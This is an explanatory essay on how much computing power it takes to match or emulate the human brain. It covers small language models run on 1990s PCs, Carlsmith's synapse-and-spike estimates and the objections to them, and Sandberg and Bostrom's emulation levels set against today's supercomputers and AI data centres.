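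One reader of the original post pointed out that an overhang in 1997 does not imply one today. Chess may be simple enough that programmers have now found nearly the best way to play it on a given machine. There was never an overhang for adding two whole numbers, because the obvious method is already close to the best. The chess results can't show whether thinking in general is more like chess in 1997 or more like addition.

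### Language models on old PCs

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The best-known models run in data centres, but hobbyists have run small ones on very old computers. Much of their work relies on a short program that Karpathy published in 2023, which runs models of the same design as Meta's Llama 2. He also trained several tiny models for the program to run, which write simple children's stories.

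EXO Labs, a company that wants AI to run on any hardware, describes one attempt in *Running Llama on Windows 98*. It bought a PC with 128 megabytes of memory on eBay for £118.88, and Tom's Hardware identifies the processor as a 350-megahertz Pentium II. Yeo (2025), a retrocomputing enthusiast, adapted Karpathy's program for DOS, the operating system most PCs used before Windows, and tested it on a range of machines. The table gives their results in tokens per second. A dash means there is no result for that combination.

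| Machine | 260,000 parameters | 15 million | 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486, 66 MHz, early 1990s (Yeo) | 2.1 | – | – |
| Pentium MMX, 200 MHz, 1996 (Yeo) | 15.3 | 0.43 | – |
| Pentium II, 350 MHz, about 1998 (EXO Labs) | 39.3 | 1.03 | – |
| Pentium M, 1.7 GHz, 2004 (Yeo) | 332 | 11.6 | 1.7 |

Even the VAX could probably have run the smallest model. Its parameters take up about a megabyte, and each token needs around half a million operations, so the VAX might have produced a token every few seconds. That is slow but usable for writing stories.

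Larger models soon become impractical. EXO Labs estimated that a version of Llama with a billion parameters would produce 0.0093 tokens per second on the Pentium II, or one every 108 seconds. A paragraph of a hundred tokens would take about three hours. The model is far too big for the PC's memory, so the PC would have to keep reading parts of it from disk.

The models that run at a reasonable speed are also not very good. In 2026 a user tried a model with 50 million parameters on a 1 GHz Athlon, another old PC processor, and got about 1.3 tokens per second. SupraLabs, which made the model, quotes the user as calling it "somewhat silly and inconsistent". These experiments show that old computers can run programs nobody had thought of when the computers were new, but not that a program with anything like human abilities would fit on one.

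The old computers did not do the training either. A common rule of thumb is that a language model should learn from about twenty tokens per parameter, and training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Training the 15-million-parameter model would therefore take 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The Pentium II ran that model at only about 30 million FLOP/s, and at that speed the training would have taken about 28 years. The training data would also have been a problem, because two much larger language models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the children's stories.

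Old hardware can train a sufficiently small neural network. A programmer known as dbrll wrote *ATTN/11* (2026), a transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) for the PDP-11, a minicomputer of the 1970s. It has 1,216 parameters and learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. The first version would have needed about 6.5 hours of training. Dbrll cut this to an estimated 2.5 hours by setting a separate learning speed for each part of the network, then rewrote the program in the processor's own instructions, using whole-number arithmetic. The real machine finished training in five and a half minutes, about seventy times faster than the first version would have on the same hardware. But researchers at Google had published the transformer only in 2017, and dbrll checked the arithmetic with modern tools before moving it to the PDP-11.

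### How people found the better software

The computers of the 1990s could have done much more with today's software. It is less clear whether people could have found that software at the time. Bayesian Investor's *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that faster hardware causes progress in algorithms by letting researchers test more of them.

The output rule that Hinton regretted is a good test. Early networks used a smooth curve that flattens out at both ends, so a unit with a very large input hardly responds to further changes, and training becomes slow. AlexNet used a simpler rule, which leaves a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that networks with this rule trained several times faster, and thought that without it they could not have experimented with networks as large as AlexNet.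 The rule doesn't require a modern computer, and it takes less arithmetic than the old curve. Bayesian Investor blames the delay partly on the theoretical belief that the rule had to be smooth, and counts its discovery as weak evidence that hardware drives progress, because researchers found its value by trial and error.

Karpathy's experiment supports this reading. He put the simpler rule into the 1989 network, changed nothing else, and saw no substantial gain. Anyone who had tried it on the digit reader at the time would probably have dropped it, because its value became obvious only in networks that nobody could yet afford to train. The discovery that the starting weights were bad fits the argument less well. Bayesian Investor treats it as mild evidence for the importance of ideas, because researchers made it more by understanding the problem.

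The dependence on hardware is easier to see in chess. Stockfish's developers test a change by having the new version play thousands of fast games against the old one on volunteers' computers. Many changes add only a few rating points, too few to detect in a few dozen games. At ten minutes a game, a single 486 would have needed about ten weeks to play 10,000 games. Stockfish has gone through many thousands of such tests, so a programmer in 1994 could have run it but would have had great difficulty developing it this way.

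Programmers sometimes make great progress on the same hardware. The blog shkspr.mobi gives the example of the Sega Megadrive, a games console whose early games were simple and flat. Eight years later, its games had smooth scrolling, much better music and some three-dimensional graphics, and enthusiasts even got Wolfenstein 3D, a shooting game for PCs, to run on it. The blog attributes this to better tools, better algorithms and the designers' ingenuity. However, some of the hardware also improved. Later cartridges held several times as much data as the early ones, and the cartridge for Virtua Racing, one of the console's most impressive three-dimensional games, contained an extra processor. The developers also worked on other computers, which kept getting faster.

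## How much computing power it takes to match the brain

The LessWrong experimenter could find out how much computing power championship chess requires by slowing Stockfish down until it played about as well as Kasparov. That method requires an existing program, and in 2020 nobody had one for the full range of human mental work. The brain was the only working example, and Carlsmith wrote the fullest study of what it implies about the computing power needed. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. His training is in philosophy, so he relied heavily on conversations with more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists. He warns that these experts may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

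### What "enough" means

Carlsmith wanted to find a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for any mental task a human brain can do, given the right program. A task means producing suitable outputs from given inputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, writing code that solves it, or taking a paper submitted to *Nature* and reviewing it within a week. He was asking about a functional match, so the machine would not have to be conscious or be the same person as anybody.

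An amount of computing power can be enough to match the brain without being the minimum needed. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to build a brick bridge and knows of only one other bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the builder must first work out how many bricks would do the same job as the steel. The brain is more like the steel bridge, because it may not work by anything resembling a FLOP.

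His figures also take for granted that the computer has plenty of memory and can move data fast enough to keep its processors busy.

### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith most trusts what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's cells. Simulating every molecule would take an enormous amount of computing power, but a model can leave out most of a cell's chemistry if it gets the signals the cell sends to other cells right. What happens inside a cell can affect the brain's performance only by changing those signals.

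Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the core of the estimate is a multiplication:

| Factor | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ | 10 |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| FLOP for each spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ | 10,000 |

The number of synapses in the brain is uncertain, partly because synapses are visible only under an electron microscope and start to decay soon after death. Textbooks give an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each of the brain's 10¹¹ neurons.

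The firing rate may look low, since some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second. The best evidence for a low average is the energy that spikes use. Peter Lennie calculated from this in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second. At an average of 1.8, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body. Direct recordings tend to give higher rates, but they may miss neurons that seldom fire. By one estimate, over 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

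The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that a synapse works simply. An arriving spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a program can imitate this with one addition. The addition doesn't have to be very precise, because a synapse seems to have only a few dozen distinguishable strengths at most. The high figure of 100 FLOP allows for complications, such as the way a real synapse changes the voltage gradually as channels in the cell's membrane open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets 40 FLOP for this.

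The FLOP per spike therefore accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude between the low and high totals. It is also the hardest of the three factors to estimate, because better measurements of synapses and firing rates would not show which details of a synapse a program can safely ignore.

The choice of when to count arithmetic matters even more, and it does not appear in the table. The multiplication counts arithmetic only when a spike arrives, whereas many brain simulations update every synapse at fixed intervals. With an update every millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, so even one FLOP per update reaches or passes the top of the range. Carlsmith thinks the brain's tasks do not require updating idle synapses, and that eliminating those updates is a problem for engineers. If he is wrong, his totals could be several orders of magnitude too low.

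A model must also compute when each neuron fires. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second or more, which roughly cancels the difference. With the simple units of an artificial neural network, updated a hundred times a second, the whole brain would take 10¹³ FLOP/s. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, would take about 10¹⁵. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of how electrically charged atoms flow through a neuron's membrane, would take about 10¹⁷. Carlsmith believes these equations are more detailed than necessary, and that many computational neuroscientists would agree.

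The computing power needed for learning is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how the brain learns. In an artificial network, backpropagation takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, which suggests that including learning would double the estimate. Some biological changes are also slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small outgrowths that carry many synapses appeared or disappeared over two weeks. Carlsmith guesses that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning as well, but he counts learning among his largest uncertainties.

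There are also reasons to think the whole range is too high. Suppose someone who knew nothing about computer design applied the same method to Nvidia's V100 graphics processor, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip's real capacity is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The estimate is about 200,000 times too high because it treats each transistor as doing arithmetic by itself, when the chip combines many transistors to do each operation.

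In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, the type of processor in the Atari 800. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods did not reveal how the chip processes information. Neuroscientists may have the same difficulty with neurons. In the brain, the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways. Part of the reason may be that neurons are unreliable, so the brain uses many of them to represent one quantity. A computer would not need so many copies. Carlsmith finds such reasons for a lower estimate of the computing power needed more persuasive than the reasons for a higher one, though he admits that a model which leaves out something essential would not work at all.

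### Copying one part and scaling up

Moravec avoided the question of which biological details matter by looking at what a piece of the brain does. He chose the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue in the eye that processes an image and sends the result to the brain along about a million fibres. From his work on robot vision, he knew that a program needs about 100 calculations to detect an edge or a movement in one small patch of an image. He allowed ten detections per second for each fibre, since people cannot tell separate images apart much faster than that:

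10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

By his figures, the brain is about 75,000 times as heavy as the retina. He rounded this up to 100,000 and arrived at 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain.

Both halves of this calculation are open to dispute. Moravec put the retina's weight at 0.02 grams, but Sarpeshkar puts it at 0.4 grams, which would reduce the brain's total to about 4 × 10¹². Scaling by the number of synapses could raise it to 10¹⁵. Sandberg objected in 1998 that volume was a poor guide because the retina and the brain have different structures, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec thought this would underestimate the brain's total, since neurons in the retina are unusually small and tightly packed.

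Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes the retina sends out. Carlsmith estimates that these networks need 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000 calculations per second. Scaling these figures up in the same ways gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the brain.

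The functions Moravec left out probably don't need ten thousand times as much computing power as those he included. The networks predict a cell's spikes, which is a different task from just extracting useful information from an image. The amount of computation they use also depends on design choices that nobody has shown to be necessary. One of them uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to predict the spikes of 2,500 cells in a salamander's retina from a picture 50 pixels wide. An image-recognition network can name the main object in a much larger picture ten times a second with half as much computing power.

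Carlsmith uses that image-recognition network, EfficientNet-B2, for a separate estimate based on the visual cortex. The network needs about 10⁹ FLOP per image, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching their speed takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, he has to guess what share of the brain's capacity does the same job, and how much larger the network would have to be to handle unusual pictures as well as people do. His guesses run from 0.003 to 1 per cent for the share and from 10 to 1,000 times for the size, which gives totals between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

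He describes these guesses as "very made-up". The visual cortex also takes part in prediction and learning, and in mice its activity reflects the animal's own movements, so naming objects may not take up any definite share of it. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Still, the result is weak evidence that 10¹⁷ is not much too low.

### Limits from energy and communication

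Physics may limit how much computing power it takes to match the brain. The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information (a one or a zero) releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ordinary FLOP takes in two numbers and produces one, so it erases at least as many bits as one number contains. With eight-bit numbers, an ideal computer using as much power as the brain could reach about 10²¹ FLOP/s.

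This would be a firm limit if the brain had to erase bits to compute. In theory it does not, because a machine can keep enough information at each step to run the computation backwards. A brain that worked this way could exceed the limit.

Most of the physicists and computer scientists Carlsmith asked about this thought it very unlikely. The brain is warm and noisy, and a single spike in the cortex releases at least ten billion times the minimum heat for erasing one bit. The brain also uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ molecules of ATP, its main fuel, per second. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the useful work of one FLOP, which would put the ceiling at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. The case for a ceiling therefore depends more on how inefficient neurons appear to be than on Landauer's principle itself.

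Another approach starts from how much information the brain moves. AI Impacts estimated this in traversed edges per second, or TEPS, a measure of how quickly a computer can follow links through a large random network. It treated each synapse as a link and each arriving spike as one step, which gave the brain 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight of the top supercomputers had a fairly constant ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

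The assumption about balance is the weak point, because engineers and evolution work under different constraints, and the ratio of arithmetic to communication in computers has changed over the years. The answer also depends on which resource is compared. Christiano estimated that a V100 moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain does, which suggests that the brain's computing power is no greater than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But if each synapse stores about a byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together would have at least 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

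In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a shorter account of the same work, Carlsmith (2020) thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. These are personal judgements, and he stresses that experts disagree. Counting only arithmetic speed, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about a hundred PlayStation 5 consoles.

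### Why other estimates differ

Several well-known estimates use the same multiplication with different numbers, even when they appear to use another method:

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Operations per spike | Total per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, upper estimate | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 | 10¹⁷ |
| AI Impacts | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1 to 2 | 500 to 600 | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
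| Carlsmith | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Byrnes | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 to 1 | 1 | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |

Bostrom's 1998 figure is high mainly because it assumes that neurons fire an average of 100 times per second. By Lennie's estimate, that rate would take far more energy than the whole body uses. Bostrom also counted five bits per signal as five operations and rounded the result down. At one spike per second, his other numbers give 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, close to the middle of Carlsmith's range.

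AI Impacts' figure is not fully independent of the other estimates, because its count of traversed links is a count of spikes arriving at synapses. Borrowing the supercomputers' ratio therefore amounts to allowing more than 500 FLOP for each spike, a number that nothing about synapses supports. These estimates agree to within a few orders of magnitude partly because they all start by counting spikes, and if spikes are the wrong thing to count, all of them are unreliable.

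The lowest figures in the table come from *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who starts from Carlsmith's calculation and argues for the low end of each factor. He prefers 10¹⁴ synapses because the higher count assumes that neurons throughout the brain have as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. One FLOP per spike seems enough to him because some synaptic activity may amount to simple logical operations such as "and" and "or". He treats 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

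Byrnes would go lower still, because he expects people to write programs that use the brain's methods without simulating its cells. His example is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate the console perfectly struggled to reach full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, which was a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs could play the same games well enough with a less exact imitation. By analogy, Byrnes would reduce the figure for the brain by a factor of perhaps 100, though he says he offers no justification for this number.

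He gives a 75 per cent chance that a gaming PC of January 2023, with a graphics card capable of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run an AI that thinks at human speed and does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He assumes that people have already spent about three years making the program more efficient. He thinks the most likely way he could be wrong is that researchers may miss some principle that makes the brain efficient, and make up for it with far more computing power. The Super Nintendo example doesn't rule this out, because the people who wrote the fast imitations knew what the console was supposed to do.

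### Whether one neuron is a whole network

The most serious challenge to the low figures is that a single neuron may do much more than add up its inputs. Neurons receive most of their signals on dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body. Dendrites can produce their own spikes, and Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded these in rats five to ten times as often as spikes from the cell body.

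Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) tried to measure this complexity by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one large neuron from the cortex. They fed random signals into the model's synapses and trained the networks to predict its voltage and the timing of its spikes to the millisecond. A good match took a network of seven layers with 128 channels (sets of units) each. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

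Carlsmith calculates that the large network needs about ten million multiplications and as many additions to imitate each millisecond of the neuron's activity. That is 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, so a PlayStation 5 could imitate about 500 neurons. A brain of 10¹¹ neurons would need 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his main range.

He counts this as real evidence for a high figure, but gives several reasons for caution. The researchers expected that a smaller network might be enough. The brain may not depend on the exact timing of every spike, in which case much of the network's precision is unnecessary. Predicting a system can also take far more computation than the system itself performs. For example, forecasters need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane couldn't do a supercomputer's work.

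Multiplying by 10¹¹ also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as the one in the experiment. Only about 16 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cortex, and most of the rest are small cells in the cerebellum with comparatively few synapses. Counting only the cortex reduces the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Even then, the brain would have to perform more than one useful FLOP per molecule of ATP, whereas Christiano thought each FLOP would take at least ten molecules. It seems more likely that the artificial network is an inefficient way to describe a neuron.

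Dario Amodei, then advising Open Philanthropy, gave a more general argument that dendrites cannot add much computation, based on the fact that they form a tree. Suppose a simple model neuron uses one FLOP to add each of 1,000 inputs and 10 FLOP to compute its response, for a total of 1,010. A more realistic model might divide the inputs among ten branches. Each branch adds its 100 inputs and uses 10 FLOP to compute its own response, and the cell body then combines the ten results in the same way. The total is 1,120 FLOP, 11 per cent more. Since a tree cannot have more branching points than inputs, dendrites can increase the computation at most about elevenfold.

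However, this argument assumes the model already does some arithmetic for every input at every moment. The low estimates count computation only for inputs that receive a spike. If 100 or 1,000 branches each need an update every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, the computation required could rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000. Jonas told Carlsmith that dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the computation a simple model needs.

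Beniaguev and colleagues proposed an experiment that could help settle the matter. Researchers would try to train a single biological neuron to do a job that the seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. LeCun's group used a network of many units to recognise digits in 1989. If one neuron could do the job alone, that would be very strong evidence that a few FLOP per spike is far too low an estimate. Christiano was very sceptical that one neuron could.

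### Glia and chemical signals

About half of the brain's cells are not neurons. Many of these are glia, which biologists long regarded as a support system that feeds and protects neurons. There is now good evidence that some glia also help process information. In zebrafish, Mu and colleagues (2019) found that star-shaped glia called astrocytes track evidence that the fish's actions are having no effect, and then make the fish change its behaviour.

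If a glial cell takes as much computing power to model as a neuron, cell counts suggest that including glia would less than double the brain's total, a small increase compared with the other uncertainties. (The ratio of glia to neurons is about one to one, not ten to one as people believed before counting methods improved.) Zhu and colleagues (2012) estimate that a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 per cent as much energy as a neuron, which would be strange if glia did most of the brain's computing. On the other hand, a single human astrocyte may contact about two million synapses, so modelling one could take much more computing power than modelling a neuron.

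Chemical messages that spread outside the synapses can change how whole circuits of neurons respond, and they are one reason why the wiring map of *C. elegans* does not predict the worm's signals. But they are slow, and many of them affect large groups of cells at once. In some cells it takes about 400 spikes to release a single packet of one such chemical. So a program could probably represent a message of this kind with one number for a whole region and update it only occasionally.

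Electrical synapses, which pass current directly from one cell to another, are much rarer than chemical synapses, but they work continuously, so a model may have to update them a thousand times a second. Unless they are about a thousand times rarer than chemical synapses, they could account for most of the arithmetic. Carlsmith doubts that they add much, mainly because neuroscientists treat their role as minor, but he recognises that neuroscientists may think so partly because of what their instruments can measure.

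### Whether operations are the right unit

FLOP/s estimates for the brain measure how much digital computation would replace what the brain does. They do not assume that the brain is a digital computer, though some people object to them because it isn't one. Sarpeshkar points out that a circuit using continuous currents can multiply two quantities with four to eight transistors, while a digital circuit of similar precision needs about 3,000. If neurons exploit their physics in the same way, a digital computer may need many operations to reproduce something the brain does with very few resources.

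A more practical objection is that memory bandwidth may be a tighter limit than arithmetic. Suppose the brain's synapses receive a total of 10¹⁴ spikes per second and each spike needs one FLOP. Ten PlayStations could do the arithmetic. But for each spike, the computer must also fetch the synapse's strength from memory. At one byte each, this takes 10¹⁴ bytes per second, the combined memory bandwidth of more than 200 PlayStations.

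Byrnes thinks a functional match would need far less memory than a byte per synapse. He guesses that at least a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge found in language models, and that this knowledge would fit in about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes, which is a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, he notes that someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would accumulate about the same amount. His gaming PC could read all 10 gigabytes 100 times a second.

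Jacob Cannell, who has also written about the hardware that human-level AI would need, objected that compressing memory so tightly would greatly increase the arithmetic. Byrnes replied with a rough comparison to the language model GPT-3, which uses about 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a word and learn from it. If a tenth of the cortex runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s and spends 0.3 seconds on a comparable thought, it uses ten times as many FLOP, even though its memory is supposedly less compressed than GPT-3's. The comparison depends on treating one word from GPT-3 as equivalent to one human thought, which is hard to justify.

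In 2024 Byrnes withdrew part of the memory estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He now feels safer saying that a brain stores no more than 100 gigabytes. That is several times the memory of the graphics card in his example, but he stands by his original odds.

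## What an emulation needs and what today's machines can run

The gaming PC that Byrnes has in mind would only have to think as well as a person. A brain emulation would also have to reach its answers the way one particular brain does, which can take far more computation. Suppose someone takes half a minute to multiply two three-digit numbers in their head. A computer can get the answer with one multiplication, but an emulation has to work out what every neuron did during that half minute. That takes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the figure Sandberg and Bostrom give for a fairly simple model of the whole brain.

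Arithmetic is an extreme case because people are bad at it, but the same thing happens to some degree with every ability. Someone writing a functional match can discard any brain mechanism once they find a way to get the same result with less computation, while someone writing an emulation must first learn that the mechanism doesn't matter, since the person's memories and habits might depend on it. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the first emulations to need more detail than later ones.

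### The levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has eleven levels of detail. The three least detailed leave out individual neurons, and the eleventh, quantum physics, has no estimate of its hardware requirements. This table gives the other seven. A compartment is a piece of a neuron short enough to have nearly the same voltage throughout. A petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

| Level | What the program keeps track of | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) |
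|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neurons | When each neuron fires, and the state of 10¹⁵ synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and membrane channels in 10¹⁵ compartments | 10²² | 10 |
| 6. Metabolism | Concentrations of about 100 substances in each of 10¹⁶ compartments | 10²⁵ | 1,000 |
| 7. Proteins | Concentrations of about 1,000 proteins and other substances, and the activity of genes | 10²⁶ | 10,000 |
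| 8. Protein states | The different forms each protein can take | 10²⁷ | 100,000 |
| 9. Protein locations | Where in the cell each form is | 10³⁰ | 1 million |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and velocity of 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10¹¹ |

Each FLOP/s figure is the product of the number of things to update, the operations per update and the updates per second. At level 5, for example, 10¹⁵ compartments each take about 1,000 operations, 10,000 times a second, which gives 10²² FLOP/s. These numbers are rough, and the roadmap contains a few errors. Its factors for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The 1,000 operations at level 5 seem to be a count per millisecond, but the table applies them every tenth of a millisecond, so 10²¹ may be closer to what Sandberg and Bostrom intended. A tenfold error matters little here because the next level needs a thousand times more computation.

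Level 4 exceeds 10¹⁷, the top of Carlsmith's range, mainly because it updates idle synapses too. At first, memory grows much more slowly than the number of operations. Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the operations by 10,000 but increases memory by only a quarter, because the program stores about as many numbers but needs far more operations to update each one.

In an informal poll Sandberg and Bostrom held at a 2007 workshop, most of the experts thought an emulation would need something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need parts of level 8 or 9. John Fiala, who proposed the list of levels, thought level 4 was the minimum needed to capture what is specific to one person's brain, and that level 6 or lower was probably necessary to capture everything the cells contribute.

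Research since then gives some support to those who wanted more than level 4. Xinhua's *Study finds individual human brain cells capable of complex computations* (2026) reports that Israeli and Dutch researchers used computer models and AI tools to compare neurons from different species, and found that single human neurons can carry out more complex computations than those of other mammals. But like the experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, this concerns what a neuron can compute, which may be much more than the brain needs from it.

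### How to tell that a level is detailed enough

For an emulation to leave out the finer levels, their details must affect the coarser ones only through a few quantities that the program tracks. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation. Computers have it, so a program can imitate a games console exactly by tracking its ones and zeros and ignoring the currents in its wires. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep changing the large ones. Nobody knows whether the brain has scale separation or, if it does, at what level. If it has none, no simplified model can emulate it.

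The most direct test would be to model a small piece of brain in as much detail as possible, then simplify the model step by step until its behaviour noticeably changes. The last version before the change is detailed enough for that piece. Izhikevich's neuron model is a modest example of how much simplification could reduce the computation needed, since it reproduces at least as many firing patterns as the Hodgkin–Huxley equations while requiring far less computation. But it leaves out the currents that produce those patterns, so it would be the wrong model if the currents themselves mattered, for instance in learning.

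Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny initial difference grows until the two histories have nothing in common. Even a perfect copy of a brain would soon drift away from the original, so researchers can't require an emulation to match the original's spikes. A fair test is whether the emulation differs from the original by more than the original would differ from itself if some of the random noise in its cells had been different.

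Matching recordings of brain activity is not enough either. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that very different combinations of cell properties can produce similar activity, so a model can fit the recordings and still be wrong about the mechanism. They want models to predict what happens when an experimenter silences or stimulates particular cells, and to control a body. For a whole person, the test would also have to include learning and memory. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably be severely confused and unable to form new long-term memories.

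### One chip, a supercomputer and a data centre

Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra is a leading AI chip, and it is reasonable to assume that a large AI data centre has half a million of them. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, ranked first on the public list of supercomputers at the end of 2025. Nothing below would change much if a newer machine were twice as fast.

| | Blackwell Ultra | El Capitan | AI data centre |
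|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 8 × 10¹³ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Memory | 288 gigabytes | 5.7 petabytes | 144 petabytes |
| Memory bandwidth, per second | 8 terabytes | 240 petabytes | 4,000 petabytes |
| Typical communication delay | under a microsecond, inside the chip | about 2 microseconds | up to tens of microseconds |

The chip figures are for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. AI programs do about thirty times as many operations per second on the same chip by multiplying large tables of low-precision numbers, but a brain model consists mostly of small, separate updates that don't fit this pattern well.

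A single chip is far too small for a human brain at any of these levels. Its memory would have to be 28,000 times larger to hold a level 4 emulation. The next table shows by what factor the larger machines fall short of running an emulation in real time, assuming the program reads the brain's whole state from memory at every step.

| Level | El Capitan: arithmetic | El Capitan: memory | El Capitan: bandwidth | Data centre: arithmetic | Data centre: memory | Data centre: bandwidth |
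|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | at most 6 | 1.4 | 34 | enough | enough | 2 |
| 5 | 5,600 | 1.8 | 420 | 250 | enough | 25 |
| 6 | 5.6 million | 175 | 42,000 | 250,000 | 7 | 2,500 |
| 7 | 56 million | 1,750 | 420,000 | 2.5 million | 70 | 25,000 |

At level 4, memory bandwidth is the tightest limit. At level 5 it is arithmetic, and the data centre could run the emulation about 250 times slower than real time. From level 6 on, the emulation doesn't fit in the data centre's memory, so it could run only by storing some of its data on disk. Even with enough memory, the arithmetic would make it extremely slow. At level 10, emulating one second of brain activity would take the data centre about 8 × 10¹⁵ years, more than half a million times the age of the universe.

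The bandwidth problem at level 4 mostly disappears if the program accesses a synapse's data only when a spike arrives. At one spike per second, 10¹⁵ synapses of 8 bytes each require 8 petabytes per second, a thirtieth of what El Capitan can deliver. Memory capacity and communication between chips then become the main limits. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for mammals in general. They estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory, using models with no more than five compartments. One Blackwell Ultra can do roughly all the arithmetic for a mouse's 70 million neurons, but holding the data takes four to seven.

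At the same compute and memory per neuron, a human brain's 86 billion neurons would need at most 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and 2.6 petabytes. On paper, El Capitan has enough of both. Today's largest computers are therefore probably big enough for a human brain if a handful of compartments per neuron is sufficient. If each neuron needs thousands of compartments, as level 5 assumes, they are hundreds or thousands of times too slow.

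Communication is harder to put in a table, because it depends on which neurons connect to which. The main difficulty is the number of messages rather than the delay for each one. A spike usually takes about a millisecond to reach another neuron, so the machine can collect a millisecond's worth of spikes before sending them. But a neuron has thousands of targets, which may be on thousands of different chips. If each of 10,000 chips had to send a separate message to every other chip for each millisecond of brain activity, and each message took a microsecond to send, sending alone would take ten milliseconds. The emulation would run ten times slower than a real brain even if the arithmetic took no time. Programmers can reduce the sending time by grouping messages and by keeping neighbouring neurons on the same chip.

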